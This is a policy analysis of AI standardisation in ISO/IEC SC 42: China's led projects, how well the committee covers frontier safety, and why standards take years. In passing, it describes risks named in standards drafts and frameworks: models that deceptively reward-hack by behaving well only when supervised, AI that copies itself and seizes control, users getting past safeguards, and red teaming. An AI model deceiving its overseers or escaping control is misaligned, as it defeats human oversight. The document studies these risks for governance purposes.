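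China's most contested proposal in the public record was the framework for describing machine learning models that the United States and the United Kingdom opposed at Versailles. Seven other countries abstained, including France and South Korea. By December 2025 SESEC listed the proposal with the code for an approved work item, so it must have passed despite American and British opposition.

The Seoul plenary agreed, over an American objection, to hold a second ballot on a Korean proposal on lightweight AI. The resolution gives no reason, but a second ballot suggests that the first did not get enough votes or experts. The first is the closest thing to a failed ballot in SC 42's public record, though the project went ahead after the second.

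### What the Chinese-led documents cover

SESEC's December 2025 report lists 11 documents that Chinese experts have led or are leading in SC 42.

| Document | Subject | Type | Status, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24372 | Overview of computational approaches to AI | Technical Report | Published 2021 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring how well a system sorts things into classes | Technical Specification | Published 2022 |
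| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Process for managing data quality | International Standard | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 5392 | Reference architecture for knowledge engineering | International Standard | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical Specification | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 17903 | Overview of machine learning computing devices | Technical Report | Published 2024 |
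| ISO/IEC 4213 | Performance measurement for a wider range of tasks | International Standard | In development |
| ISO/IEC 25623 | Framework for describing machine learning models | International Standard | In development |
| ISO/IEC 25872-1 | Adding knowledge to pretrained models | International Standard | In development |
| ISO/IEC TS 42112 | Making model training more efficient | Technical Specification | In development |
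| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Addressing risks in generative AI | Technical Specification | In development |

China led 15% of SC 42's published documents and about 8% of its active projects, based on the committee's totals for September 2025. These figures are close to China's share of the committee's experts. SESEC calls all six published documents that China led "international standards", but only two are formally International Standards, and two are Technical Reports.

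Nine of the 11 documents are about data, computing or measuring performance, as one would expect if Chinese experts work mainly on what Chinese industry is good at. The other two are about controllability and generative AI risks.

At its Seoul meeting, SC 42 changed the scope of its guidance on human oversight, which has a Japanese editor, to say that it extends TS 8200, the Chinese-led document on controllability. A Chinese-led text can therefore shape later work by others, and counting documents doesn't capture this influence. But the United States and the United Kingdom were at the meeting and recorded no objection, so they presumably thought the text sound enough to build on.

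China may move towards more sensitive subjects. WG 5's plans for the next five years or more include a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks). The mirror committee also says it will push for international adoption of its own benchmarks, including frameworks for evaluating AGI. A proposal on evaluating very capable models could therefore reach SC 42 through a group with a Chinese convenor before a body such as BSI made one. It might be useful, but its authors would choose which capabilities to measure and might leave out the dangerous ones.

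### ISO/IEC 5259-4

China led ISO/IEC 5259-4, a 2024 standard that officials in Beijing often cite. It provides a process framework and is one of six parts in a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. The other parts cover the overview and terms (Part 1), characteristics of good data and how to measure them (Part 2), management requirements (Part 3), oversight by boards and senior managers (Part 5), and displaying the results (Part 6). The editors of Parts 2, 5 and 6 in 2024 came from Japan, South Korea and the United States.

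Chinese accounts tend to leave out that 5259-4, which China led, is one part of a shared project. Fan Kefeng of CESI described it to reporters as China's international standard on AI data quality, and SESEC's list gives it the title of the whole series. A reader could easily conclude that China wrote the world's standard on AI data.

Fan's claim that EU bodies use 5259-4 in assessing compliance should also be treated with caution. The fullest version is in Fu (2026), *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* ("China leads the development of 29 foundational international AI standards"), an article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. There, Fan refers to "relevant EU institutions" but doesn't name them or say how they adopted the standard.

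Fan could mean that European standards bodies adopted the text as a European standard, as they often do with ISO and IEC texts and did in 2024 with the risk guidance that Deussen edited. They may instead have cited it in a document of their own. Neither step would make it a harmonised standard for the AI Act, and Fan doesn't claim that it is one. Most likely, Fan means that Europeans found the standard useful and mentioned it, which would be a respectable success for a document about process.

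### The claim of 78 standards

Xinhua's English report of SAMR's November 2026 press conference says that China led all 78 standards. Fu's more careful Chinese report of the same event says that China has taken the lead (牵头) in developing 29 foundational standards, and that SAMR has coordinated and promoted (统筹推动) the work of 15 technical bodies on another 49 for particular industries. The 78 is the sum of these two figures.

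Fu also reports that China is translating 78 of its own national AI standards into 12 languages. The matching number appears to be a coincidence.

Neither report defines "led". In SC 42 it seems to mean providing at least one of a project's editors or leaders. China's list includes the new version of 4213, although SC 42 supported an American, Michael Thieme, as co-editor with Lingzhong Meng of China. ANSI could also claim to lead it. If every country counted this way, their totals would add up to more than the number of standards.

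SAMR doesn't say how many of the 78 belong to SC 42, but the figures from 2025 give a rough limit. Of the 29 foundational standards, 11 could be the ones on SESEC's list. For the other 18 to be in SC 42 too, China would have had to start them all in the 11 months after December 2025, whereas SC 42 added only 17 projects from all its members in the year to September 2025. Many of the 18 much more likely belong elsewhere in ISO and IEC. SAMR names human-computer interaction as one of their main subjects, and JTC 1 has a separate subcommittee for user interfaces.

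The 49 standards for particular industries are probably almost all outside SC 42. Fu's examples are:

- a model for running smart cities, which has just become an official project, with experts from 16 countries
- the first part of a series on predictive maintenance, which uses AI to anticipate when factory equipment will fail
- two published standards for the water industry, on management and data
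- a new ISO committee on logistics, whose secretariat China holds.

The last of these isn't a standard. The others show what can be called an "AI standard". A document on managing data in waterworks may be good, but it has little bearing on who will write the rules for frontier models.

SAMR also does not say how many of the 78 are finished. The Chinese verb in both phrases, like "development" in the English, covers drafts as well as publications. In SC 42, six were finished at the end of 2025, and Fu's examples include at least three more from other committees.

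There is even less evidence of use. Apart from Fan's remark about the EU, the two reports name no government, company or auditor that applies any of the 78. China itself may not use everything it leads. An Alibaba Cloud expert who helps write the generative AI guidance told the mirror committee that the guidance's technical content was unlikely to apply directly in China, so the national version would differ substantially.

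Officials have a reason to count generously. Exovera found that Chinese authorities judge their standards work largely by such counts, and the press conference was aimed partly at people who would be pleased by a high number. The industry ministry's 2024 guidelines set a target for China to take part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. That is easier to meet than a target for leading them, and SAMR's figure of 78 exceeds 20 whether it counts standards China led or only took part in.

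A fair summary of the claim is that China is active on AI across many ISO and IEC committees, with perhaps 11 to 20 of the 78 documents in SC 42. The upper figure is a guess that allows for a busy 2026.

### State direction and commercial interest

The Chinese state clearly coordinates and pays for some of this work. Ministries attend the preparatory meetings and set the targets. Exovera found that government spending on international standards had risen steadily, including money set aside for fees at the international organisations, though the amounts were unclear. For a frontier safety standard, it matters whether the state uses this coordination and funding to win votes and obstruct texts, or mainly to help Chinese companies take part.

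In the public record for 2024, two or three of about 20 SC 42 projects were Chinese, which is little sign of the flood of weak proposals that critics of China's subsidies fear. Weak proposals could have been rejected in the working groups before reaching a plenary, and China's mirror committee wants to submit more. But so far India and South Korea have added at least as much to SC 42's workload without drawing similar suspicion.

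The evidence for coordinated voting is weaker. The only coordination that could matter is with other countries, and SC 42 doesn't publish which countries vote together in its ballots. In the 68 plenary resolutions from 2024, the closest thing to a bloc was Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom, not China and its partners. Australia objected twice, and the other two countries objected both times. The three may have consulted one another, or they may have read the same draft and disliked it. Their matching objections don't prove coordination, and neither would a Chinese vote that matched Russia's or Pakistan's.

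There is better evidence for commercial motives. The companies at CESI's April symposium wanted to sell abroad but found they understood foreign rules poorly. The meeting concluded that standards had become critical to market access, mutual recognition and compliance. Such companies benefit from international standards that their engineers helped write and customers abroad already accept. The royalties that DigiChina mentioned in 2018 seem less important in SC 42, since there is little to patent in a process for checking data.

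Commercial and state interests are hard to separate. When Alibaba Cloud sends an engineer to SC 42, the company may want easier exports, the engineer may want a subsidy or a promotion, and SAMR may want to raise its count of standards. The same document would satisfy all three. A text that the companies liked and the government didn't, or the reverse, would show where their interests differ, but no such case in SC 42 is public. The first such case might be a test for dangerous capabilities. Chinese laboratories that sell abroad could want an accepted certificate, while security officials could object to foreigners learning what Chinese models can do.

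China's domestic standards also give it an alternative to SC 42. By December 2025 the mirror committee and a national coordinating group had planned 344 domestic AI standards, 31 times the number that China had led or was leading in SC 42. Yang Lei of CESI told the mirror committee that China had long relied on testing methods from abroad, but was moving to a "closed-loop" system in which it would develop its own chips, models and tests. If that succeeds, Chinese companies will have less need for SC 42 tests in their home market, and SAC will lose less if SC 42 produces a bad test or none at all.

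A more basic limitation is that the counts show who leads work on existing documents, but a country could weaken BSI's test without appearing in any list of posts, editors or projects. A big rise in Chinese-led standards would also not by itself be a bad sign for safety, because China could lead 30 documents on data and computing without changing the test.

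## Which frontier safety subjects the committee has taken up

SC 42 has no known project devoted to tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds of acceptable risk, or safeguards for the most capable models. Its published safety standards cover how organisations should manage and test AI in general, and leave each one to decide how much risk to accept. Singapore's unfinished method for testing generative AI comes closer, as does China's unfinished guidance on generative AI risks, whose outline mentions weapons and loss of control. No public record shows China opposing a frontier safety proposal in SC 42, probably because nobody has made one.

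### ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894

ISO/IEC 42001 specifies a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its work. ISO has similar standards for quality and information security. An organisation that wants a certificate must adopt an AI policy, assess and treat the risks of its AI systems, consider their effects on people and society, audit itself, and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting how the organisation tests a system and planning how it will tell users about incidents. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

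Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation also sets its own risk criteria. If a laboratory decided to release any model that completed fewer than 45 of the 50 tasks in BSI's hypothetical network-intrusion test, an auditor could check that it had recorded and applied this limit, but would have no basis in 42001 for objecting that the limit was far too high. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, so it doesn't certify any particular model.

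ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, is less demanding because it contains only guidance. It adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to managing risk. An organisation identifies its risks, estimates their consequences and likelihood, compares them with its own criteria, decides what to do about them, and monitors them. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the guidance is for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI, so it covers both a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool and a frontier laboratory. It would help the laboratory organise an assessment of a model's hacking skills, but it does not specify which skills are a concern or what result should stop a release.

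SAC complained about some of these gaps when it proposed its guidance on generative AI, making criticisms that a British safety researcher could also have made. On the proposal form, ISO's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), it wrote that 23894 lacks objectives and risk sources specific to generative AI and doesn't cover consequences and likelihood in enough detail. It added that 42001 has no controls for the particular risks of generative AI, and that no ISO standard identifies who is responsible for dealing with them.

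### The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing

SC 42 created the 42119 series at Versailles in October 2024, with Germany abstaining. It began with an overview of testing AI systems (Part 2) and a document on verification and validation (Part 3), which check that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose.

Part 2 is now a published Technical Specification. According to ISO's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), it contains requirements and guidance on applying ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on software testing, to AI. Testers choose techniques to suit a system's risks. ETRI, a South Korean research institute, led the work and says it took more than five years. Part 2 would help a tester plan and document BSI's intrusion test, but the tasks and the pass mark would have to come from elsewhere.

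Part 7 is about *red teaming*, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system do something it shouldn't. ETRI proposed this part too and supplies its editor, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. The article's examples of what red teams might find include false information from generative AI and users who get around a system's protections. According to *Red teaming*, a record from Serbia's standards body, ISS, the planned scope is "technology-agnostic guidance" on identifying risks, choosing objectives and ways of attacking, and planning and running the exercise. In August 2026 the project had not reached the committee-draft stage, according to *Red teaming* from DIN, the German national body.

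An evaluator from a safety institute would recognise most of this as good practice. But the method can be applied to almost any risk, so a team could follow the guidance fully while testing a chatbot only for rude answers.

### Singapore's proposal: ISO/IEC 42119-8

Part 8 covers generative AI. Singapore proposed it as a Technical Specification, and members approved it by ballot in 2025, so at least two-thirds of those voting must have supported it. It belongs to the testing working group that SC 42 shares with SC 7, JTC 1's software engineering committee. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), it builds on the AI Verify toolkit and a starter kit for testing language model applications, both from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA. The public project records don't name its editor.

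The British national body, BSI, posted the proposal and its reasoning for public comment. *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* says that organisations test generative AI in fragmented and inconsistent ways, and that industry, including model developers, increasingly wants standard methods. The proposed document would make results easier to reproduce and compare.

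The proposed document would cover two main kinds of test. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so different models' scores can be compared. Red teaming is open-ended. Testers change their prompts in response to what the model does, and may find weaknesses that no benchmark tests for. The document would explain the strengths and limits of each, and how to interpret and document the results. The proposal cites joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 and February 2025, and testing tools from Singapore and the UK. It is therefore a deliberate attempt to bring the institutes' methods into SC 42.

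Its limits are also deliberate:

- It covers systems that take text prompts and return text. A test in which a model operates software tools inside a simulated network, as BSI's probably would, goes beyond this.
- Its red teaming includes only attacks made through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and model inversion (reconstructing the training data from a model's answers).
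- It would give a qualitative specification of what an assessment should address, without figures such as a minimum number of prompts.
- The risks it names are hallucination, toxicity, misinformation, bias and disclosure of sensitive data, along with a general reference to misuse. It doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control.

Singapore thus left out test values from the start, before an opponent could ask to remove them. This was reasonable, because a minimum of 500 prompts might be excessive for a restaurant's chatbot and far too low for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. But two laboratories could both follow Part 8 even if one tested much more thoroughly than the other.

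No objection to the proposal from China or anyone else is public. The proposal discusses at length how it relates to an existing project on evaluating language processing, and says it will avoid "overlapping or diverging content". This suggests that other experts were worried about duplication, a common complaint in SC 42. By June 2026 the working group was still preparing the text, according to ISO's page for a project of the same title. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore call it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI, though it isn't yet a standard.

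### China's guidance on generative AI risks: ISO/IEC TS 25568

SAC's proposal names An Qing, who has an Alibaba email address, as project leader. Like Part 8, the proposed document is a Technical Specification. WG 3, the trustworthiness group, is developing it. It had reached the committee-draft stage by May 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*.

The Indian national body has published the form and the accompanying draft, so outsiders can see what China asked for. ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, the outline from June 2024, came through WG 3's planning group, under an Irish convenor. Experts from other countries probably had a chance to shape it before the ballot, so some lines may not reflect a Chinese preference.

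The outline begins with eight objectives that organisations should consider when identifying risks, including "No catastrophic threat to human, society and environment by generated knowledge". Under that objective, the draft refers to easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also warns that generative AI can already find vulnerabilities in hardware and software and write code to exploit them, which is the concern behind BSI's intrusion test.

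Another objective, on human autonomy, includes avoiding "uncontrollable model autonomy". The draft gives the example of deceptive reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn higher rewards by behaving differently when humans are supervising it. Its table of risks lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models on people's judgements, as a new source of this problem. Researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI use the same concepts.

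The outline lists these severe risks alongside many ordinary ones. Its heading on catastrophic threats also covers obscene content and emotional attachment to chatbots, and under another clause, output should match "mainstream social values". Several of the outline's phrases closely resemble the draft profile of generative AI risks that NIST, the American standards agency, published in April 2024, which also put CBRN information and obscene content in one list. The outline's breadth looks like the dilution that Wong and Fedasiuk's account of Chinese safety policy might lead one to expect, but a Chinese proposal that borrows American categories is weak evidence of an attempt to impose a foreign idea of safety.

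The draft's treatment of responsibility is more troublesome. It argues that malicious users are difficult to manage at the level of the generative model, and that the companies providing platforms, services or products should manage them instead. It also says that no single party should be accountable for what malicious users do. A later table assigns responsibility for malicious use to providers and regulators, and doesn't list the developer of the underlying model.

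This division is reasonable for a company that rents a model and builds a shopping assistant on it. It works badly for open-weight models, because anyone can run one without a provider, and only the developer can test it and add protections before release. Alibaba publishes many of its models with open weights, so its engineer had a commercial reason to favour the clause. American developers of open models would benefit equally.

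The most useful parts of the outline were also still empty. The headings for assessing each objective's consequences and likelihood had nothing under them, and the clauses on risk treatment and controls were blank. Under a good likelihood clause for CBRN weapons, a developer might have to measure how much a model helps a novice compared with a search engine, and how easily users can get past its refusals, rather than just "consider" the possibility. Some objectives used "shall" but applied it to the wrong thing. According to the draft, "generated knowledge" shall consider its influence on safety, but an auditor can't hold a model's output to a duty.

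No country's objection to the project is on record. Members voted on it between the two 2024 plenaries, so neither set of resolutions mentions it, and the result can only be inferred from the project's approval. SESEC reports that the Chinese mirror committee wants to complete and publish it. According to Xinhua, SAMR says that China developed it "with multiple countries", which fits how a working group operates.

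When this project's text is published, outsiders will have a rare opportunity to check whether a safety document lost content in SC 42, by comparing it with the 2024 outline. If the passages on weapons and uncontrollable autonomy are missing, it would be surprising if China had removed them, since it proposed a document that contained them.

### What frontier developers and safety institutes treat as core

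Outside SC 42, there is considerable agreement about what a frontier safety programme should contain. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The British and American institutes concentrate on testing models, especially for the ability to help with biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The British institute also studies abilities that might let a model escape human control.

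In a typical company framework, the company defines a dangerous level of ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and tests each new model for signs of it. If a model reaches that level, the company must add specified safeguards before release. The safeguards usually include protecting the model's weights from theft and stopping users from misusing the model.

The table shows which of these subjects SC 42's documents cover. "Partly" means that a document covers the subject in general terms but leaves out what is distinctive about frontier models.

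| Subject | Closest SC 42 documents | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 42119-7 and 42119-8, on red teaming and testing generative AI | Partly. They describe methods, but their scopes don't specify which dangerous abilities to test |
| Risk thresholds | 42001 and 23894 | No common thresholds. Each organisation sets its own criteria |
| Safeguards against misuse | TS 25568, on generative AI risks | Partly. The outline names weapons and malware, but had no controls in 2024 |
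| Loss of control | TS 25568, TS 8200 on controllability, and 42105 on human oversight | Partly. Only TS 25568 is known to mention models that deceive their supervisors |
| Incident response | 42001, and 24970 on logging | Partly. They help an organisation record incidents and tell users, but don't set up reporting to governments or other laboratories |
| Protection of model weights | None specifically. SC 27 is writing guidance on security threats to AI | Mostly left to another committee |

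Each of the six subjects has some connection to SC 42's existing work. A national body that wanted a frontier standard could therefore present it as an extension of that work, for example as a new part on dangerous capabilities in the 42119 series. The new part could take its definitions and test procedures from the committee's existing documents and deal only with the difficult questions.

The committee's documents can also appear to cover a safety problem that they address only in part. Those on oversight assume that an operator needs to observe an automated system and take over from it when necessary. A frontier laboratory also faces the possibility that a model may behave well only while it is being observed, and better monitoring screens would not solve that problem.

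### Proposals that met resistance, and proposals nobody made

Neither SC 42's published resolutions from 2024 nor the list of earlier ballots from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) includes a proposal for a test of dangerous capabilities or a set of frontier risk thresholds. There is no report of a later proposal failing, though one might have failed without publicity. The proposals that met resistance were on more ordinary subjects, and the resistance came from Western countries.

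At Versailles, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to a ballot on assessing the reliability of AI systems. Germany and the United Kingdom objected to one on a template for documenting ethical implications. All four countries objected to a proposal, with an Indian nominee as editor, on the quality of generative AI's output. That project went ahead despite the objections of these four influential members, and the Singaporean proposal lists it as an approved work item under a slightly different title.

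The resolutions don't record reasons for these objections. The three proposals may have been vague or duplicated other work. Duplication was the problem in another case. In Seoul, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 considered a proposal from SC 7 for a standard on testing machine learning systems. SC 42 thought it overlapped too much with its own project on the subject and preferred that it not proceed. If it did proceed, SC 42 wanted it in the two committees' joint working group. No country recorded an objection to this position. This is the clearest known example of SC 42 trying to stop a testing standard, and its motive seems to have been to avoid duplication.

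Cases where a subject was narrowed are harder to find, since narrowing mostly happens before publication. The limits on red teaming in Singapore's proposal are the best example, but the proposal presents them as a way to focus on what governments and companies actually do.

The United Kingdom was in the best position to propose a test for frontier models. In November 2024, both co-convenors of the joint working group on testing were British, one representing SC 42 and the other SC 7. The UK also has one of the strongest government institutes for evaluating frontier models. The United States also had such an institute, and it supplied SC 42's chair and committee manager. There is no sign that either country proposed a test for dangerous capabilities or refused a request to do so.

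Members of the international network of safety institutes could have proposed a frontier safety project without China. The network's founders include Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, all of which take part in SC 42. Five of them could have supplied the experts that a new project requires. The proposal would still have needed two-thirds of the votes, but even a failed vote would have shown who was opposed.

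### How China's domestic position compares

China's official documents acknowledge severe AI risks. TC260, the national cybersecurity committee, published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The original warns that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and help people carry out cyberattacks. It also describes a future risk that AI systems will acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. The revision gives loss of control more prominence and adds principles for grading risks. Neither version is binding or sets out tests that a laboratory must pass.

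China's more demanding rules concern content. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must assess its security. Under TC260's basic requirements for these services, published in 2024, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. The same document tells providers to pay attention to AI that can deceive humans or replicate itself, and to misuse for malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it gives no comparable figures for those dangers.

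TC260 already uses numerical pass marks in safety tests, so Chinese experts can hardly object to them in principle. They could more plausibly say that nobody yet knows the right number for a biological risk, and many Western scientists would agree.

Some Chinese organisations have gone further than the government. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a frontier risk framework with warning levels and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. SESEC reports that China's mirror committee for SC 42 is developing a national document on evaluating the *alignment* of large language models, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. In China "alignment" can also mean conformity with official values, and it is unclear from the title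 which of the two the tests will measure.

| | Main approach to severe risk | Legal force | Who decides the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | TC260's framework, alongside strict rules on content | The framework is voluntary, but security assessments for public services are compulsory | The state for content; no common level for severe risks |
| United States | Government testing by agreement with developers, plus state laws such as California's | Federal testing is largely voluntary | Mostly the developer |
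| United Kingdom | Testing by the AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Mostly the developer |
| European Union | The AI Act and a code of practice for general-purpose models | The Act is binding; signing the code is optional | The developer, subject to review by the Commission's AI Office |

The EU's code of practice, from July 2025, names four risks that developers must always consider: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These overlap heavily with TC260's list. Governments differ more in enforcement and in what else they count as safety. The EU can require developers to assess severe risks, while Britain and the US federal government mostly rely on cooperation. China has strong powers over AI companies but has used them mainly to control content.

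SAC could accept a test of whether a model helps users make biological weapons without departing from China's published policy. SAC and the US government might both be less comfortable with a requirement to share results with foreign evaluators, particularly results on cyber skills. A British proposal would avoid much of this difficulty if it covered only test methods and did not require laboratories to disclose their scores.

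### Why the gaps exist

Chinese opposition is the weakest explanation. SAC recorded no objection at either plenary in 2024, and it put weapons and deceptive models on SC 42's agenda through its own proposal. British or American delegates may have expected China to resist a frontier test and decided not to propose one. But no participant has publicly said this happened, and the ballot rules would have given such a proposal a fair chance of passing.

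Immature science explains more, at least for testing. Singapore acknowledged in its proposal that assessment methods lack consistency. SC 42 chose the Technical Specification, a document type for subjects that are still developing, for Parts 2, 7 and 8 and the Chinese guidance. A test of whether a model helps novices make a weapon is especially hard to standardise, because researchers can't let the novices finish making one. They have to measure intermediate steps and argue about how much those steps matter.

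Yet SC 42 could address some of the missing subjects without better measurements or agreement on how to score a biology test. It could write a standard on which incidents a laboratory should report, to whom and how quickly. A standard could also require a laboratory to name the person who may halt a release, or to set its thresholds before it sees the test results.

Company reluctance may help explain those omissions. The proposal implies that developers told Singapore's regulators they wanted common test methods, which save money and make it easier to reassure customers. A common limit is less attractive because it could stop a product. Both the Seoul commitments and the European code let companies choose their own thresholds, and the Chinese outline relieves model developers of much of the responsibility for misuse. American and Chinese companies could easily both oppose common limits.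 The evidence is indirect, though, since no company is known to have opposed a frontier proposal in SC 42.

The availability of other forums probably explains the committee's choice of subjects as much as the science does. Safety institutes test models with the developers' cooperation and exchange methods through their network. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that American developers founded in 2023, publishes its own guidance on evaluations. In Europe, developers of the most capable models can rely on the code of practice to show compliance with the AI Act until a harmonised standard exists. Specialists who want to influence how laboratories behave next year therefore have little reason to spend three years working in SC 42.

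The same people also stay away because they need to keep some of their work secret. Anyone can buy Part 2 of the testing series for 159 Swiss francs, and a government won't publish its most revealing questions about pathogens there. BSI could standardise the procedure and keep the test tasks secret, but it would then face the same distrust that helped to get the NSA's ciphers rejected.

Working outside the committee also excludes China without anyone having to outvote it. China isn't a member of the safety institutes' network, and its developers have no duty to follow the methods that come out of it. This approach is tolerable for a government concerned mainly with its own laboratories, but does much less to address the risks of a powerful open-weight model released in Hangzhou.

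## Why standards take years

The SC 42 standards with public dates took roughly three to four years each. Votes and comment periods account for only 38 weeks of that, and most of the rest is probably spent drafting, answering comments and waiting for meetings. No public record shows anyone deliberately delaying one of these standards, but an opponent can add months at several points, sometimes with only one partner's help. Headquarters cancels projects that run too long, so a few such delays could stop a standard that most members want.

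### The time built into the rules

Even if every country liked BSI's hypothetical network-intrusion test, ISO/IEC would still require four rounds of voting or comment and allow the secretariat and headquarters time to prepare for each.

| Stage | Default vote or comment period | Longest handling time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12 weeks | 2 weeks to review the proposal, 6 to report the result |
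| Committee draft | 8 weeks | 4 weeks to compile comments, 16 to prepare the enquiry draft once members agree |
| Enquiry draft | 12 weeks | 16 weeks to prepare the final text |
| Final draft | 6 weeks | 12 weeks to circulate it, 6 to publish the standard |
| Total | 38 weeks | 62 weeks |

If everyone took the full time allowed, these steps would take 100 weeks, or almost two years. That doesn't include the time the experts need to write the text and agree on it.

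In practice the staff can work faster. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, is dated 22 September 2023, and the finished standard came out on 18 December. Circulation, voting and publication therefore took about 12 weeks, half the time the current rules allow.

SC 42 can also shorten or skip votes. The chair may cut the proposal ballot to eight weeks after consulting the proposer, the committee manager and headquarters. Skipping the committee draft and the final vote, where the rules allow it, saves another 14 weeks. With all three shortcuts, an International Standard needs 20 weeks of voting, the same as a Technical Specification by default. A Publicly Available Specification needs eight weeks.

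The shortcuts for International Standards mostly suit undisputed texts. ISO and IEC tell chairs not to skip the committee draft if doing so could harm consensus or quality, so a disputed test for dangerous capabilities would be a poor candidate for that shortcut.

Choosing a lesser document saves weeks of voting, but writing it can still take years. The *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) listed a Technical Report on AI in health informatics at the working-draft stage in September 2024. By June 2026 the report had only reached its final ballot, according to ISO. SAC supplied a long outline for its Technical Specification on generative AI risks in June 2024, but almost two years later the project was still at the committee-draft stage.

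### How long SC 42's documents have taken

The table gives dates for six International Standards. It counts the first three from the day each project was under way, and the other three from the April 2020 plenary that agreed to ballot them, so the totals for those last three include several extra months.

| Standard | Start | Enquiry draft | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23894, risk management | 6 June 2019 | 21 January 2022 | 6 February 2023 | 44 |
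| 42001, management system | 26 August 2020 | 9 November 2022 | 18 December 2023 | 40 |
| 42005, impact assessment | 9 August 2022 | February 2024 | 28 May 2025 | 34 |
| 5338, AI life cycle | April 2020 | – | December 2023 | 44 |
| 5339, guidance for applications | April 2020 | – | January 2024 | 45 |
| 5392, knowledge engineering | April 2020 | – | March 2024 | 47 |

The risk guidance, 23894, is only 26 pages long and adapts an existing ISO guide. ISO/IEC approved the project in June 2019 and registered a committee draft a year later, but took almost 20 more months to produce the enquiry draft (ISO/IEC, 2023). The management standard missed the due date given in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) by nearly four months. The impact-assessment standard came out about ten weeks early, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*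 (2025).

ISO usually estimates that its standards take about three years from proposal to publication, which is consistent with the range Sheehan and Feldgoise gave. SC 42 is a little slower. The pandemic may be part of the reason, since the committee held its fifth to tenth plenaries online.

There is no public dispute over any of these six texts. China led 5392, which appeared within three months of two other standards from the same plenary. Three parts of the data-quality series, presumably the three that this plenary also put to a ballot, came out together in July 2024, and China led one of them. Chinese leadership doesn't seem to have noticeably sped up or slowed down a project.

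About two-thirds of the time spent on 42001 had passed before the enquiry draft. All three standards with full dates needed another 12 to 16 months after that draft, although the remaining votes take only 18 weeks. Answering comments and revising the text presumably took much of the remaining time.

The proposal stage, by contrast, can be quick. ISO/IEC opened the ballot on a framework for certifying AI systems on 2 July 2024. By 11 October, *Resolutions from the 7th and 11th October 2024 JTC 1/SC 42 Plenary* (2024) treated the project as approved and set up a joint working group to write the framework.

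SC 42 may find it hard to speed up, because its workload is growing faster than its output. The committee's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2021) listed 29 active projects, and the number rose to 44 in 2024 and 61 in 2025. The committee published 12 documents in the year to September 2024, and its total number of publications rose by eight the following year. At those rates, it would need five to eight years to finish the 61 projects, even if it accepted no new ones. Some may be short amendments or preliminary items, so the true backlog is probably smaller.

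The 2024 plan listed training new editors as a challenge, and an earlier plan noted concern about "call fatigue" among people with too many online meetings. A frontier safety standard would compete with other projects for editors and for participants' evenings. It would also need specialists from AI laboratories and safety institutes, who are scarce and have urgent work elsewhere.

### What an opponent could add

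SAC could slow BSI's test without winning a vote. Other members could do the same, including the United States.

| Move | Support needed | Time it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade SC 42 to study the subject first as a preliminary work item | Probably a simple majority, or BSI's consent | Up to 24 months |
| Disagree with the plan to revise a committee draft or send it to the enquiry vote | Two P-members | About 36 weeks, if the resulting meeting fails to agree |
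| Get a technical change accepted after the enquiry vote | The working group | Up to 18 weeks, for circulating and voting on a final draft |
| Disagree with the chair's decision after the enquiry vote | Two P-members | The wait for a meeting |
| Appeal | One P-member | Publication only, since work continues up to and including the final ballot |

The 36-week figure assumes that the two countries use all eight weeks they have to object. Members then need at least four weeks' notice of an online working group meeting, and the group has up to 12 weeks to produce another draft. Comments on that draft take eight weeks, and the secretariat has four more to compile them. If the full committee had to meet in person, the notice period would be 16 weeks and the total would be 48.

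Two countries can't repeat this indefinitely, because the chair may decide after the meeting that the other members agree. A third or fourth committee draft is likely only if the objections have wider support or the text has real problems.

An accepted technical change can also delay a standard, and this is easier to overlook because the change looks helpful. Suppose BSI's test passed its enquiry vote comfortably, and SAC suggested a better way to isolate the test network from the internet. If the working group accepted the suggestion, SC 42 would have to hold another vote instead of publishing directly, which would delay the improved test by some months.

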